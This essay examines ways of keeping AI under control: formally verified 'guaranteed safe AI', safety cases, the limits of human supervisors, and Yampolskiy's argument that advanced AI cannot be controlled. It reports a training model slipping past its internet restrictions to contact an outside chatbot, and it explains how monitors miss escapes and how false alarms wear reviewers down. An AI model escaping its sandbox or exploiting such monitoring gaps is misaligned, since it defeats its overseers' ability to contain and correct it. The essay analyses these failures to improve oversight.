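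An agent's actions are usually easier to monitor than the meaning of what it writes. A few lines of code can check which addresses it emails, which files it changes and how much money it spends. Such a monitor could have blocked the use of a colleague's password, but it couldn't have determined whether the agent should have asked its owner for help sooner, which is also part of what people mean by staying within scope.

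### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of proof from cars to AI in general. Their paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), calls a system "guaranteed safe" if it has a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the system's surroundings respond to what it does. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee can take forms such as a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation.

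In the car example, the world model is the equations of motion and the limits on acceleration and braking. The safety specification is that the car must never reach the obstacle. The verifier is whatever checks the proof that a car that passes one test will still have room to stop after the next.

The obvious objection is that nobody has a good enough model of the world. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to mathematical models, and that models of complicated physical systems are too rough to support strong guarantees about the real ones. Even for a car, a proof doesn't cover burst tyres unless the model includes them.

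Under Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, the world model doesn't have to be complete, and how much detail it needs depends on the specification and the use. Where feasible, it should also overestimate what could happen. For example, an engineer who knows only that a car brakes at between 5 and 8 metres per second squared can assume 5 in the proof, and the result will hold for the whole range. The car will then keep more distance than it usually needs.

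This answer is convincing for measurable physical limits, but much less so for the effects of a new drug or a political message. If the model allows for every possible effect, the verifier will reject almost everything, but if the model leaves some out, the guarantee may be false.

A further objection is that people can't write down what counts as harm. The definition allows for a set of safety specifications instead of one, so people can require a system to satisfy several reasonable versions at once. For example, a delivery robot might have to stay out of the road as both the highway code and a nervous pedestrian would define it. But this fails if all the versions omit the same harm, just as voting fails when all the voters make the same mistake.

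For many jobs, the verifier can check each action a neural network proposes, or an ordinary program the network writes, before either takes effect. Nobody then has to prove anything about the network itself. Some people also doubt that anyone could prove anything useful about a network with billions of numbers in it.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple set up to develop the idea. Proofs have also become much easier to produce since 2024. For example, Claude helped to find the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. A verifier that once needed years of expert work may soon take fairly little work to build. But the Riemann Hypothesis is about numbers, so its proof needed no world model. Easier proofs will help most with software, where the definition of a programming language can serve as the world model, but they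 don't help anyone to model a conversation.

### Safety cases

A developer who cannot fully prove that a system is safe can still give reasons to believe it is. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The British nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should also be able to explain why their most advanced systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

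A safety case starts from a claim, such as "no model in this training run can reach the internet", and divides it into smaller ones: the computers have no outside connection, the software that isolates the model has no known holes, and an alarm will go off if something gets through. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as a network diagram, the results of attempts to break out, or a count of the staged escapes that the alarm detected. A critic can then challenge a particular step in the argument.

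On 28 September 2026, the day it announced the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published guidelines for such documents. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

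The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main technical measures. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, keep it in an isolated environment that they regularly try to break out of, and store records of its actions where nobody can alter them. A monitoring system should be able to pause a run automatically and call someone. The guidelines also ask staff to write down their objections in advance and senior leaders to approve each run. They cover only training, not later use by employees or customers.

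OpenAI has since put some of this into practice. Control Room requires every research job that runs agents to have an approved safety case. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after another escape in September, and The Insider reports that it resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now reviews safety before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. It relies on several layers of protection in case one fails.

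Like redundant hardware, layers of protection help much less if they fail together. For example, if the only way out of a sandbox (an isolated environment) is through a channel other than web traffic, a monitor that checks only web traffic will miss every escape. A safety case should therefore include evidence about how the layers fail together.

thezvi thinks the full list would be a great improvement but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He wants OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when the safeguards prevent it. That is sensible from the standpoint of reliability too, because near misses are more common than disasters, and so give a usable failure rate much sooner.

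A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that it was full of errors and had missed the danger, partly because the people who wrote it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was already safe.

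An outside reviewer with the power to refuse permission makes this less likely. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for its decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product. A company that writes, reviews and approves its own safety case has a strong interest in approving it.

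### The person who supervises

Many plans for controlling AI rely on a human supervisor who can step in. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial plants and aircraft, explains why this is a problem. Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable at it. They then leave people with whatever they couldn't automate, and ask them to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

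Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't pay close attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Operators' skills also fade, because someone who spends years watching a machine gets little practice at the job. When the machine fails, the operator needs unusual skill, since something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators, because the operators so rarely have to act.

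Recent studies of doctors support both points. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun to use AI in some of their colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time before they began using AI and 22.4% of the time afterwards. Other changes at the clinics may explain part of that drop, because the study wasn't randomized.

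OpenAI's escape in September shows that oversight can also fail in the arrangement between a person and a machine, even when each partly works. A model in training found a gap in the internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. Staff had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and they weren't sure whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later.

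False alarms make the reviewer's job harder. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, 100 of which are harmful. A monitor catches 99 of the harmful ones and wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000. The reviewer gets about 1,100 alerts a day, and 91% of them are false, so someone who dismissed them all unread would usually be right.

OpenAI has a rule that helps a little. Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’* reports that staff who receive a particularly severe warning should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the warning is false. Airports insert pictures of weapons into some X-ray images of bags, which gives screeners something to find and shows how many they miss. The same method would measure how likely an AI's supervisor is to miss a problem, and a safety case could use that probability instead of assuming that somebody is watching.

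### Can anyone control advanced AI?

In *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that all such measures will fall short. He says computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before putting much effort into it, but nobody has shown that highly capable AI can be controlled. He focuses on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution to that would also cover the easier ones. He concludes that the best anyone can hope for is "Safer AI". He thinks that isn't enough when humanity's existence is at risk, since people might get only one chance.

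One of his arguments is that no AI can obey every possible order. If someone orders it to disobey, obeying that order is itself disobedience, and so is refusing it. This is correct, but it doesn't affect an emergency stop. A machine whose only commands are "stop" and "continue" can obey both every time, because neither refers to obedience. As with the undecidability theorems, the impossibility applies to a demand that covers every case, and most of what people need is narrower.

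Choosing the hardest case also limits the conclusion. A proof that nobody can control a self-improving superintelligence would not show that an invoice agent is uncontrollable, although a way to control the superintelligence would probably work on the agent too. Yampolskiy acknowledges that people can verify a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe and that it is "in every sense fully controllable", and he leaves the cases between such a program and superintelligence for future work. He also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, which a single counterexample would refute.

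Yampolskiy's strongest point is that small risks add up. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year, the chance of at least one in a century is 63%, which is an excellent reason to reject a 1% annual risk. But if better engineering reduces the annual risk to 0.01%, the chance over a century falls to 1%. People could reasonably call that too high, but it is a very large improvement, and a standard of perfect safety ignores it.

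Partial guarantees are also useful for the systems people already use. If the bank's own software limits payments to £500, an agent would have to find a fault in that software, use another account, or persuade someone to raise the limit. These are real possibilities, because today's agents have already found unexpected ways out of closed environments, and they become more likely as agents become more capable. Yampolskiy says researchers generally agree that such restrictions would hold a superintelligence only temporarily. An owner who depends on the limit therefore has to test it again whenever a more capable agent starts using the account.
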